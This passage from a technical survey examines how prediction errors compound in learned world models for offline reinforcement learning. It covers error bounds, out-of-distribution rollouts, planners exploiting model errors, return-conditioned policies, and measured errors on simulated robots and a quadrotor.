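The recursion adds up sizes, as if every error pushed the rollout in the same direction. Errors are vectors, though, and can point in different directions. If the model is linear, with matrix $A$, and makes a new error $\delta_j$ at step $j$, the sum is exact:

$$\hat s_n-s_n=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}A^{\,n-1-j}\,\delta_j$$

Liu and colleagues prove a general form of this identity and point out that the terms may reinforce one another or cancel.

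If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of 0.01, the typical total error in a single state variable is $0.01\sqrt{1+L^2+\dots+L^{2(n-1)}}$. After 100 steps, it is 0.03 for $L=0.95$, 0.10 for $L=1$ and 4.1 for $L=1.05$. All three are well below their worst cases, but the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest.

A real model's errors are rarely independent. The hopper passes through nearly the same states on every hop, so a model that underestimates one push-off will probably underestimate the next. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is exact in a simple case of this kind, a linear system whose model is off by the same constant in every prediction.

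The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Liu and colleagues construct a system of four numbers in which every difference shrinks over time, and compare two ways of summarising it in one number. The first summary has lower squared error one step ahead (0.040 against 0.051) but higher squared error two steps ahead (0.059 against 0.031). So choosing a model by its one-step error can lead to the wrong choice even without any instability.

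The bound is also loose because $L$ describes the worst pair of states anywhere, which a rollout may never go near. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, estimated the factor from the network's weights and the connections between the 50 nodes of a simulated system. With every node connected to every other, the estimate was about 225 per step. The median error did not grow between steps 4 and 32, and none of the three runs diverged, although error growing by that factor would ruin a forecast within a few steps. On a sparser system with an estimated factor of 24, all three runs diverged. A growth rate measured along actual rollouts, like Singh's, is more informative than a constant calculated from the weights.

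### Rounding, sampling and memory in token models

Rounding into 100 uniform bins makes $\varepsilon$ at least half a bin, or 0.5% of the range, and more training cannot lower it. With $L=1$, the total error could reach 7.5% of the range after 15 steps and 50% after 100 if every rounding error pointed in the same direction. If the rounding errors were independent, the total would typically be about 1% after 15 steps and 3% after 100.

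With quantile bins, the floor is highest in the rare states that a drifting rollout may reach.

Rounding errors can be correlated across steps. Suppose the hopper's torso tilts forward at 0.1 radians per second. Each step changes the tilt by 0.0008 radians, a fifth of a 0.004-radian bin. A model conditioned only on the current bin should assign a 20% chance to the next bin and an 80% chance to staying put. If the planner always takes the most likely token, as the Trajectory Transformer does for states, the predicted torso never moves, and after 100 steps it is 20 bins behind the real one.

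Sampling each token according to its probability would correct the average speed but add noise. Over the same 100 steps, the sampled lean would advance by 20 bins on average, with a typical random error of about four bins.

Memory can solve the problem without this noise. If the context shows that the lean entered its present bin four steps ago, the model can work out that the next crossing is due. But a longer memory also gives the model more inputs that can be wrong. With a window of $H$ past states, the recursion becomes

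$$e_{k+1}\le L_1e_k+L_2e_{k-1}+\dots+L_He_{k-H+1}+\varepsilon,$$

where $L_i$ measures how strongly the prediction responds to the state $i-1$ steps back. The error levels off if these factors add up to less than 1.

Whether memory helps depends on how the model uses it. Averaging five inputs with independent errors would cut the noise by a factor of about 2.2. In a rollout, however, errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones, and averaging does not reduce a drift that all five inputs share. A model could also use its history in a way that amplifies errors. If it estimated the torso's angular speed from two successive binned angles, each wrong by up to 0.002 radians and only 0.008 seconds apart, the estimate could be wrong by 0.5 radians per second.

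Tokens also permit a different definition of error, the chance of getting the whole sequence exactly right. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well networks memorise strings of symbols, uses the identity

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ tokens correct})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j),$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the chance of a mistake at token $j$ if every earlier token was correct. A 15-step hopper plan contains 154 generated state tokens. At 99% accuracy for each, the chance that all of them are right is only 21%. For control, this measure is too strict, because, like the training loss, it ignores how far off a wrong bin is. It also stops at the first mistake, so it contains no information about whether the model would have recovered.

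### The compounding ratio

A rollout's error at step 100 combines one-step error with compounding. Suppose one model adds an error of 0.01 at each step, reaching 1.0 after 100 steps. Another is off by 1.0 at every step, even when its input is correct, but its errors don't carry over to later steps. Both have an error of 1.0 at step 100. Shorter rollouts would greatly reduce the first model's error but not the second's.

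*SkyJEPA*, the paper on quadrotors, separates the two effects by dividing one error by the other:

$$\mathrm{CR}_k=\frac{e_k^{\text{rollout}}}{e_k^{\text{teacher-forced}}}$$

The *compounding ratio* is the rollout error at step $k$ divided by the teacher-forced error at the same step of the same trajectory. It is 100 for the first model above and 1 for the second. In the worst case of the recursion, with the same new error $\varepsilon$ at every step, $\varepsilon$ cancels and the ratio after 100 steps is about 20 for $L=0.95$, 100 for $L=1$ and 2,600 for $L=1.05$. The ratio also accounts for steps that are inherently hard to predict, such as a foot landing at step 100, because the teacher-forced error rises there too.

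The ratio can mislead. In the first steps both errors are small, so a slight change in the teacher-forced error, which is the denominator, can change the ratio a lot. The ratio can also fall below 1, for instance when the model's own trajectory is smoother and easier to continue than the real one, as *SkyJEPA* reports for the early steps of its rollouts. A poor model can have a low ratio simply because its teacher-forced error is large, so readers need to see that error alongside the ratio.

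Randomness in the environment raises the ratio of rollout error to one-step error even for a perfect model. If a state takes a random step of typical size $\sigma$ each time, the best possible forecast is that it stays where it is. That forecast is typically off by $\sigma$ when the model receives the true state at every step, and by $10\sigma$ after 100 steps without it, so the ratio is 10. The ratio is easiest to interpret in a deterministic simulator such as the hopper's, when both predictions use the same logged actions.

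## What makes a predicted trajectory out-of-distribution

The rollout error does not measure whether the training data contain anything like the imagined state, and a network's predictions are least reliable on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Researchers call these inputs *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning they have little or no probability under the distribution that produced the training data. In work on rollouts, the term covers three different faults, and fixing one can leave the others.

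### Unvisited states, unlikely actions, impossible transitions

Let $d_\beta(s)$ be the frequency with which the behaviour policy visits state $s$.

- An *OOD state* has $d_\beta(s)\approx 0$. The behaviour policy hardly ever gets there.
- An *OOD action* has $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\approx 0$. The behaviour policy would not take it in that state.
- An *infeasible transition* has $T(s'\mid s,a)=0$. The real system cannot get from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$.

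Whether a state or action is out-of-distribution depends on the dataset, while feasibility depends only on the physical system. In practice, feasibility is a matter of degree, because a network that outputs real numbers gets every transition slightly wrong.

A small maze shows all three. Two parallel corridors, each ten metres long and one metre wide, are separated by a thin wall and join only at the east end. A walker starts at the west end of the south corridor, and the goal is at the west end of the north corridor. The logged walkers go east, round the end of the wall and back west in 42 half-metre steps, staying within 20 centimetres of the middle of each corridor. If $y$ is the distance north of the wall in metres, the logs within the corridors cover −0.7 to −0.3 and 0.3 to 0.7, with nothing in between.

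Now let a learned model make a small mistake and shift the walker five centimetres north at every step.

1. After five steps east, the imagined walker is at $y=-0.25$. A real walker could easily stand there, but no logged walker did, so the state is OOD.
2. The network has no data for this position, and it generates a half-metre step north. The logged walkers would have carried on east, so the action is OOD.
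3. A real walker would hit the wall. The logs contain no collisions, however, so the network predicts an ordinary half-metre step plus the usual drift. It puts the walker at $y=0.30$, on the other side of the wall. That transition is infeasible.

The imagined walker is now back among familiar states. It can walk west to the goal, and every remaining step will look like those in the logs, although the trajectory as a whole is impossible.

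The faults can also occur separately. For example, a walker who turns around halfway along the south corridor takes an OOD action, but the turn is feasible and leads to a familiar state. Infeasible transitions cannot occur during execution, because the environment supplies every state.

### How leaving the data raises the next error

The order of events in the maze is typical. A rollout that starts in a familiar state can reach an unvisited one only through an unlikely action or a wrong transition, and the next prediction from there is likely to be worse.

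To put this into the error recursion, measure the new error at the imagined state instead of the true one:

$$\hat s_{k+1}-s_{k+1}=\underbrace{\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(\hat s_k,a_k)}_{\text{model's error off the data}}+\underbrace{f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{real system's stretching}}$$

Let $d_k$ be the distance from $\hat s_k$ to the nearest logged state, and assume that the model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0+\kappa d_k$. If the true trajectory stays within the logs, then $d_k\le e_k$, and

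$$e_{k+1}\le (L_f+\kappa)\,e_k+\varepsilon_0,$$

where $L_f$ is the real system's stretching factor. Leaving the data therefore has the same effect as a larger stretching factor. With $L_f=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, a $\kappa$ of only 0.05 raises the bound after 100 steps from 1.0 to 26. A real network's error need not grow in a straight line with distance, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.

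Similar feedback appears during execution. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) trains a Decision Transformer to also predict the next state and uses its prediction error as a warning signal. On long runs this error rises and stays high. The states are observed rather than predicted, so the error comes from the context, a recent history of states, actions and returns that has drifted away from anything in the logs. The method keeps only recent stretches of history where the error stays below a threshold set from held-out data, which improved returns over the ordinary Decision Transformer.

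### Dynamics error and distribution error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of departure in imagined rollouts. They trained groups of one-step dynamics models, not transformers, on D4RL's hopper and HalfCheetah data, then trained policies inside these models with no penalty for exploiting errors. They kept the policies whose returns the models overestimated most, ran them inside the models, and recorded two quantities at every imagined step.

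The *dynamics error*, the first term of the equation above, is the difference between the next state the model predicts and the one the simulator produces from the same imagined state and action. It measures infeasibility, and it excludes errors from earlier steps because the simulator restarts from the imagined state each time. The *distribution error* is the distance from the imagined state and action to the nearest pair in the dataset. It can be large because the state is unvisited or because the action is unlikely, and it does not separate the two.

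Across 30,000 imagined trajectories, the median of both errors rose with the number of steps. The one clear exception was HalfCheetah medium-expert, where Lu and colleagues believe the policy failed to exploit the model. The rise fits the feedback just described, but these policies had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so drift alone can't explain all of it.

Individual rollouts looked different from the medians. Errors came in spikes, after which a rollout could return to accurate predictions or familiar states. In one hopper rollout, the predictions were wrong over a stretch of steps that closely resembled the training data, and right over another stretch where the states and actions looked unlike it. Lu and colleagues conclude that errors become more likely along a rollout but do not necessarily accumulate. High distribution error tended to follow a spike in dynamics error, as one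 would expect if wrong transitions carry rollouts away from the training data.

Predictions far from the data can be accurate when the dynamics there are the same. For example, a walker heading east from $y=-0.25$ moves half a metre, as walkers elsewhere do. Wrong predictions close to the data probably come from abrupt events, such as the hopper's foot landing.

Lu and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the models could flag bad steps, and found that it detected dynamics error better than distribution error. They scored each measure of disagreement by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad step above a randomly chosen ordinary one. When "bad" meant the worst tenth of steps, the spread of the models' predictions scored 0.90 for dynamics error and 0.79 for distribution error. For the worst hundredth, the scores were 0.93 and 0.90. A planner that relies on disagreement can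 therefore still use many states that are unfamiliar but predictable, whereas a penalty on distance from the data would rule them out.

### Model exploitation

A search for high return favours plans that the model overrates, even when the model's errors are purely random. If 256 plans have the same real return, and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate is typically about 28 points too high, and the search returns that plan. Errors also tend to be larger where data are thin, so the most overrated plans are often out-of-distribution.

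Suppose the only reward in the maze is at the goal and the planner looks 15 steps ahead. The real route takes 42 steps, so no feasible plan reaches the goal within that horizon. The route through the wall is infeasible but takes only 11 steps. Even if the model generates that route once in a thousand samples, a search that maximizes reward will select it whenever it appears. Planning can therefore take a rollout out of distribution much faster than sampling from the same model would.

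Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a network on records of conventional controllers running a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They then used the network to optimise the valve settings, aiming to raise output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The optimised settings jumped abruptly, the reactor's behaviour departed far from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

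A more efficient optimiser can produce worse plans. Boney and colleagues ran two optimisers on the same learned models of HalfCheetah. The cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and resamples around the best, earned an average return of 10,955. Adam, which searches more efficiently by following the model's gradients, failed completely, and its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. They then penalised unfamiliar trajectories, using a second network trained to remove noise from past trajectories. Adam's return rose to 12,796 and the cross-entropy method's to 12,967. The cross-entropy method's gain is smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 3,000), but Adam clearly recovered. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the model was accurate after a few episodes, the plans stayed within the data, and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

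*Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) uses a similar penalty for the same reason. These experiments let the agent collect new data between rounds of training, which an offline learner can't do, so exploitation should be at least as serious offline. Training a policy inside a learned model, instead of planning with the model, doesn't remove exploitation either. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, point out that this shifts the problem of generalising beyond the data from the policy to the model. Some departure from the data is necessary, because a policy can't outperform the logged behaviour without acting differently.

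### Does sampling actions from the model prevent it?

Janner and colleagues argue that the Trajectory Transformer seldom proposes unlikely actions because it samples both actions and states from the same network.

How a planner samples candidate plans also matters. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, compares sampling action sequences uniformly with sampling them from a learned code that roughly captures the feasible ones. It proves that the code's advantage grows exponentially with the horizon. If 80% of the actions at each step kept a plan feasible, only 3.5% of random 15-step sequences would be feasible. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced TAP, tested the effect of sampling in experiments. TAP's average locomotion score fell by 37.9% when its codes were drawn uniformly instead of from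 its learned distribution.

Even when most proposed actions are good, a search that ranks plans by reward will favour those containing actions the model overrates. Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is unusual and the model overrates it. A single sampled plan has a 1% chance of including such an action at a given step, but among 256 partial plans, the chance that at least one does is 92%.

TAP's scoring rule shows how much this matters, because it has a setting for the balance between reward and likelihood. In simplified notation, a plan made of $M$ codes $z$ scores

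$$\sum_t\gamma^t\hat r_t+\gamma^T\hat R_T+\alpha\ln\min\!\big(p(z\mid s),\,\beta^M\big).$$

The first two terms are the predicted return. The last term penalises any plan whose probability falls below $\beta^M$, and $\alpha$ is large enough for this penalty to outweigh any difference in return. Above the threshold, the last term is constant, so plans are ranked by return alone. $\beta$ therefore sets how improbable a whole plan may be before it counts as OOD.

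Jiang and colleagues tested TAP with a threshold so low ($\beta=10^{-5}$) that the choice of plan depended almost entirely on predicted return. The average score fell by 30.2%, from 82.5 to roughly 58, which is slightly below behaviour cloning's 60.4 on the same tasks. All of these plans came from the learned proposals, so for TAP, drawing plans from those proposals did not prevent the drop in performance when predicted return dominated the choice.

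The Trajectory Transformer also filters out unlikely torque bins, but the filter applies to only one token at a time. A 15-step hopper plan contains 45 torques, which may each pass the filter and still form a combination unlike anything in the logs.

Drift weakens the reply further, because the network's proposals are a good guide to the behaviour policy only in states the logs cover. In the maze, the network itself proposed the step north, in a place where it had no data. Sampling actions from the model therefore guards against strange actions in familiar states, but much less so once the rollout has left those states.

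### On the data and still mediocre

An in-distribution plan can also be poor. When Jiang and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$, the penalty always applied, so TAP always chose the most likely plan and in effect imitated the behaviour policy. Its score fell by 20.2%, to about 66. Values of $\beta$ from 0.002 to 0.1 all worked well, so the parameter does not need fine tuning on these tasks.

Exploiting the model and copying mediocre behaviour both lower the final score, so the score alone doesn't show whether a planner needs more caution or less. Researchers can tell by comparing a plan's predicted return with what it earns when executed. A plan that exploits the model earns much less than predicted, while one that copies mediocre behaviour has a modest predicted return and earns about that much.

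### Asking for a return the data do not support

Return-conditioned policies such as the Decision Transformer can be out-of-distribution from the first input, before any prediction error or search, because a person sets the target return. This happens when no trajectory in the logs earned that return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective does not constrain the policy's response.

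Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a plain feed-forward network that receives the current state and a target for the average reward per remaining step. Typically, when RvS fails, its return follows the target up to about the best return in the dataset and collapses for higher targets. On Walker2d this happened with the medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns, but not with the medium or medium-expert data.

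The Decision Transformer maintained its performance on all three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that its attention mechanism could ignore an implausible return token, because the return and the state arrive as separate tokens. To test this, they joined the two into one token so that the network could not attend to the state alone. Averaged over ten runs, the modified network's performance fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. So the original was robust partly because the target had stopped affecting it, which is safer than collapse but does not deliver the requested return. However, on the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set targets above the best return in the data and report that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate.

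The mismatch can grow during an episode even though it starts without any compounding. If RvS is given a target of 3,000 points over a 1,000-step hopper episode, or 3 per step, but the hopper earns only 2 per step, the target rises to 4 per remaining step after 500 steps and to 12 after 900. If the hopper fell at that point, an observer might well blame accumulated control errors, even if the rising target was the cause.

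Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem by giving high-return trajectories more weight in training. For RvS, they also artificially raised the targets on the best trajectories and trained the network to choose the same actions. Locomotion scores rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer without any tuning of the target return. For the Decision Transformer, trajectory weighting alone was the natural remedy.

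### Treating luck as repeatable

A target return can lie well within the data and still mislead, if the trajectories that reached it were lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a gambling game with three actions, which the logged player chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, and never pays exactly 1. Of the logged plays that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the losing gamble. A policy that imitates those plays earns

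$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

on average. More data would not help, because the policy has learned exactly what the data contain.

Paster and colleagues prove when a target is safe. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves a target exactly when

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,\text{target reached}).$$

Knowing that a trajectory reached its target must give no information about how the environment's random events turned out. The gambling game fails this condition because reaching the target means the gamble was won. Each winning transition is feasible, but if a policy is trained only on winning trajectories, the gamble always succeeds in its training data.

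ESPER addresses this by grouping trajectories so that the grouping carries no information about chance events, and using each group's average return as the target. On the gambling game, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, as did CQL, which estimates average returns directly, while the Decision Transformer scored −0.02. At Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, the Decision Transformer 0.80 and CQL 0.61.

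Search can favor an action for its best possible outcome rather than its average return. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) describes a choice between an action that leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability and one that leads to 6 or 4. The first averages 0 and the second 5. A beam search that samples several next states and keeps the highest return will pick the first, because one of its possible outcomes is +10.

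Villaflor and colleagues also tested this in a driving simulation where one car follows another. Half the time the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The reward is distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash.

| Method | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target: highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
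| Decision Transformer, target: best logged controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, weaker filter on unlikely tokens | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Separate policy and world models, best worst case | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best logged controller | 78.6 | 100% |

The Decision Transformer, when given the highest target return, crashed every time the leading car braked. The default Trajectory Transformer stayed so close to the data that it did no better than behaviour cloning. Loosening its filter raised the return but caused crashes, because the search sometimes chose a future in which both cars kept going at full speed. Villaflor and colleagues' own method was the most successful. It uses one model for the driver's behaviour and another for the world's response, and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. All of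 these crashes can be explained without compounding error, although a crash late in a long plan would look much like one caused by drift.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) defends the general approach. It attributes such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the quantity people care about, and shows that when the two agree, conditioning on success improves a policy cautiously. In the gambling game, imitating the winners would raise the chance of winning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, and it loses money only because the real aim was a high average payoff.

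Luck is unlikely to explain poor scores on D4RL's locomotion tasks, because their simulator is deterministic. Paster and colleagues argue that such benchmarks hide the problem, and that it will matter more in driving, conversation and other tasks where much of the outcome is outside the agent's control.

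## Measured prediction error over long rollouts

Janner and colleagues tested how far ahead the Trajectory Transformer can predict on a simulated humanoid, which has many more joints than the hopper. Using trajectories from a single trained policy, they trained the transformer and an ensemble of one-step dynamics models, which were feed-forward networks that output a separate Gaussian for each state variable. They tuned the number of networks, the number of layers and the layer sizes, but no version of the ensemble stayed accurate for more than a few dozen steps. Over 100 steps, the ensemble's humanoid moved in physically implausible ways, while the transformer's rollouts looked the same as the real policy's.

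They also scored the models numerically:

1. From one fixed starting state, the model generates 1,000 trajectories.
2. At each time step, the 1,000 generated states give an estimate of the distribution of states that the model predicts for that moment.
3. The score is the likelihood, under that distribution, of the states that the real policy reached in trajectories held out from training.

Distance from a single real trajectory would be a worse measure of prediction error. If the policy chooses its actions with some randomness, two real runs from the same start drift apart, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors.

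Binning limits the transformer's score, because even a model that always picks the right bin spreads its probability evenly across that bin. If a variable has a range of 0.4 and is split into 100 bins, each bin is 0.004 wide, so the density can't exceed 250 and its logarithm can't exceed about 5.5. Gaussian outputs have no such limit, which if anything favours the ensemble at short horizons. Even so, the transformer's accuracy declined much more slowly than the ensemble's as the horizon grew.

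The score treats each time step separately, so a model with the right mix of poses at steps 60 and 61 would score just as well even if the movements between them were impossible. Only the visual comparison is evidence against this, and it covers only the rollouts that Janner and colleagues drew.

### Memory was not the main cause

Unlike the ensemble, the transformer takes several past steps as input, uses attention, sorts numbers into bins, and predicts the variables of each state one after another. To isolate the effect of memory, Janner and colleagues trained a version that received only one past step, and it performed about as well as the full model. They conclude that the architecture and the variable-by-variable prediction of states account for much of the long-range accuracy.

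Memory mattered more when each state variable was hidden with 50% probability at every step, because a joint angle missing from the current step may appear in an earlier one. A given variable is missing from a single step half the time, but the chance that it is missing from all of the last five steps is only about 3%.

The ablation does not separate the effects of attention, binning and the order of prediction. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) had already varied the order of prediction alone in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. They started with a feed-forward network that outputs Gaussians and uses neither memory nor bins, then added two inputs, the next-state variables predicted so far and a marker for the variable to predict next. The modified network predicts one variable at a time, so a state with 17 variables takes 17 passes.

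The comparison used 48 autoregressive models and 48 ordinary ones, all trained on logged data from nine simulated control tasks. On every task, the best autoregressive model gave held-out transitions a higher likelihood than the best ordinary one. On a running cheetah with 17 state variables, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −4.90 for the best ordinary model and −6.36 for the best autoregressive one. The gain was smaller on a cart balancing a pole, which has only five variables, where the scores were −6.81 and −7.21. Model size does not explain the gap, because small autoregressive models beat large ordinary ones.

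Predicting the next state's variables in order matters even in a deterministic simulator, where the current state and action fix all of them, because a learned model is still uncertain. Suppose a model gives even odds that the hopper's foot will land within the next 0.008 seconds. A landing changes all six velocities together. If the model samples "landed" or "still in the air" separately for each velocity, all six agree only once in 32 draws on average. In the other draws, the model's next input describes a body that has only partly landed. A model that predicts the velocities in order can make the later ones consistent with the first.

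One-step likelihood does not measure rollout error, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the models' rollouts by running policies inside them. They took policies of varying quality from four learning algorithms, estimated each policy's return from imagined rollouts, and compared the resulting ranking with the true one. The discount was 0.995, so a reward 200 steps ahead still counted for 37% of its value. On humanoid running, the rank correlation was 0.90 for the autoregressive model and 0.35 for the ordinary one. On a fish-swimming task, the two were nearly equal (0.96 and 0.95). On a ball-insertion task, the autoregressive model's ranking was worse than chance.

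These results support the part of Janner and colleagues' explanation that concerns the order of prediction, but they don't separate the effect of attention from that of binning. Binning alone could help, since a token model can't predict a value outside the range of the data, whereas a Gaussian model can predict values far outside it and then use them as inputs.

### What one policy's data can show

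The humanoid test was close to the easiest case for a long rollout, because all the data came from one policy and the transformer generated the actions as well as the states. It only had to continue a single well-practised behaviour, and any balance corrections it had learned from the policy would also reduce its own errors.

The humanoid test involves no search for reward, so model exploitation does not affect its results. The test also does not show that long-range accuracy produced the Trajectory Transformer's control scores, because the planner looks only 15 steps ahead and even the ensemble stayed accurate for longer than that on the humanoid.

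### The system matters, and so does the model

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, asked what makes error compound in one-step models. They simulated a simple system with three state variables,

$$s_{t+1}=A s_t+B a_t+\omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is random noise, and gave the matrix $A$ three equal eigenvalues $\rho$, which in the long run act like the stretching factor $L$. For each value of $\rho$, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on others.

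When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error did not compound and soon settled at a steady level. As $\rho$ approached 1, predictions quickly got worse. Above 1, they diverged so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not calculate the error. They then varied other properties of the system:

- More noise raised the level of error but not the rate at which it grew.
- Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made the error compound rapidly, but only because the entries of $A$ then added up to a stronger pull on each variable. When they limited that effect, the baseline error rose and the growth rate did not.
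- Changing the network's depth, width or amount of training data had little effect.

They conclude that the system's dynamics influence the error more than any other factor. But nearly all the models they compared were one-step models, and the test system was linear. A simple linear model predicted it about as well as a neural network did, so a better architecture could gain little. On the humanoid, two kinds of model trained on the same data differed greatly, and Singh found that changing only the training made errors shrink instead of grow on a four-legged robot. The choice of model therefore still matters when the dynamics make prediction hard.

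Lambert and colleagues also tested simulated robots, including a cart with a pole and a robot arm. The ranking of the models changed from one robot to the next. The error again often levelled off, usually after the predictions had become useless for control. A model that always predicted zero was a strong baseline by squared error, but it can't help a planner because its forecast is the same for every action. Low error over a long horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can compare plans.

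Horizons measured in steps are hard to compare across studies because steps can cover different amounts of time. A hundred steps are 0.8 seconds for the hopper and five seconds for a robot whose model makes 20 predictions a second. On real flight data from a 27-gram quadrotor, models trained on data with fewer readings per second were clearly more accurate at the same number of steps, although each step covered more time.

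### A four-legged robot over 160 steps

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) measured error on about six million logged transitions from a simulated ANYmal D, the robot that Singh studied. The data came from every stage of a policy's training, from random behaviour to competent walking, so they are more varied than the humanoid data. The model is a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. It reads 32 past steps before predicting from its own output.

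The four versions of the model differ in how many steps they predict during training. Errors are in standard deviations of each variable, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

| Steps predicted in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 67% |
| 32, after a warm-up | 0.314 | 0.429 | 37% |
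| 32 from the start (an earlier recipe, RWM-U) | 0.321 | 0.419 | 31% |
| Variable, cut when the model is uncertain | 0.288 | 0.389 | 35% |

The model trained on eight steps was the most accurate over rollouts of 32 steps and the least accurate over 160. Testing only at 32 steps would have favored the wrong model for long rollouts. The gap between the two versions trained on 32 steps is too small to be very meaningful, given the variation between training runs.

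The variable scheme uses five output networks trained on different samples of the data. When their predictions disagree by more than a preset threshold, the rollout stops, though never before the fourth step. Rollouts are short early in training and lengthen as the predictions agree more closely. This version had the lowest error over 160 steps and used 72% fewer rollout steps in training than the version with 32 steps and a warm-up. With an error of 0.389, the model still predicts about 85% of the variance in the robot's state.

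### A quadrotor over three seconds

*SkyJEPA* measures compounding with a compounding ratio, which is rollout error divided by teacher-forced error. Its model compresses a quadrotor's recent flight history into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state changes. The model feeds its own predictions back in, but it doesn't have to go through the full physical state at each step. A second network, the decoder, then converts the latent states into positions, speeds and angles. The training data are simulated ten-second flights by conventional controllers.

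At step 60, or three seconds, the ratio was about 1.4 for the latent model and 2.4 for a model that predicts the physical state directly. By then, each further step added 0.11 of new error in the latent model, about half the 0.23 added in the other model.

The absolute errors show where most of the improvement came from. One of the two decoders is an ordinary network. The other integrates the known equations of motion, for instance by summing velocity to get position, and uses a network only for corrections.

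| Model | Position error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the state | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Direct prediction, with a physics penalty in training | 7.12 m | 49.1° |
| Latent prediction, ordinary decoder | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Latent prediction, physics-based decoder | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Moving to a latent space cut the position error by 37%, and the physics-based decoder then cut the remaining error by 74%. The ratio of 1.4 probably describes the complete system, including that decoder, so it can't be attributed to the latent space alone.

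*SkyJEPA* attributes the advantage of latent prediction to straighter paths through the latent space, because the next movement is easier to predict when successive movements point in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 is a straight line, the latent model's paths averaged about 0.75. The direct model's paths averaged about −0.4, which means they often doubled back. Straightness can't be the whole explanation, though, because a second latent model, trained to reconstruct the physical state, had even straighter paths (0.95) but larger errors with the ordinary decoder (6.82 m).

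The quadrotor's controller plans only 15 steps ahead. The direct model's ratio first passed 1 at about step 12, so compounding had barely begun within that horizon. The large ratios at step 60 matter for tasks that need longer plans.

### Generating long offline rollouts with transformers

On D4RL, researchers often limit one-step models to very short rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, runs them for one to five steps when comparing them with a diffusion model that predicts whole sequences at once. *Offline Trajectory Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduces OTTO, which generates 50 steps using one transformer to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. OTTO adds a small random number to each action in a stretch of logged trajectory, then predicts the states and rewards that would have followed.

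Zhao and colleagues compared these rollouts with 50-step rollouts from MOPO, an earlier method that trains a policy inside one-step models. They looked up the true reward of each imagined state and action in the simulator. MOPO's rewards stayed near the dataset average for about five steps and then fell quickly, while OTTO's held steady for all 50 steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the transformer's accuracy, though, because OTTO's actions stay close to logged ones, while MOPO's come from a newly learned policy that may move far from the logged data.

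Zhao and colleagues also measured the average absolute error of the predicted states and rewards. Both errors were larger on HalfCheetah than on Hopper or Walker2d. On Walker2d's expert data, adding random noise of up to 0.5 to each action gave clearly larger errors than adding noise of up to 0.02 or 0.1. On the medium-replay data, which come from many different policies, the amount of noise made no significant difference, presumably because the logs already contained similar actions.

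The OTTO experiments also provide a rare measurement of how selecting for reward affects prediction error. OTTO can randomly choose which logged stretches to alter, or it can favour those with high rewards. In its most selective mode, it alters each stretch several times and keeps the versions with the highest rewards. All three reward-seeking modes produced a larger gap between predicted and true reward than random choice did, as expected from model exploitation, though on medium-replay data the gap stayed small even in the most selective mode.

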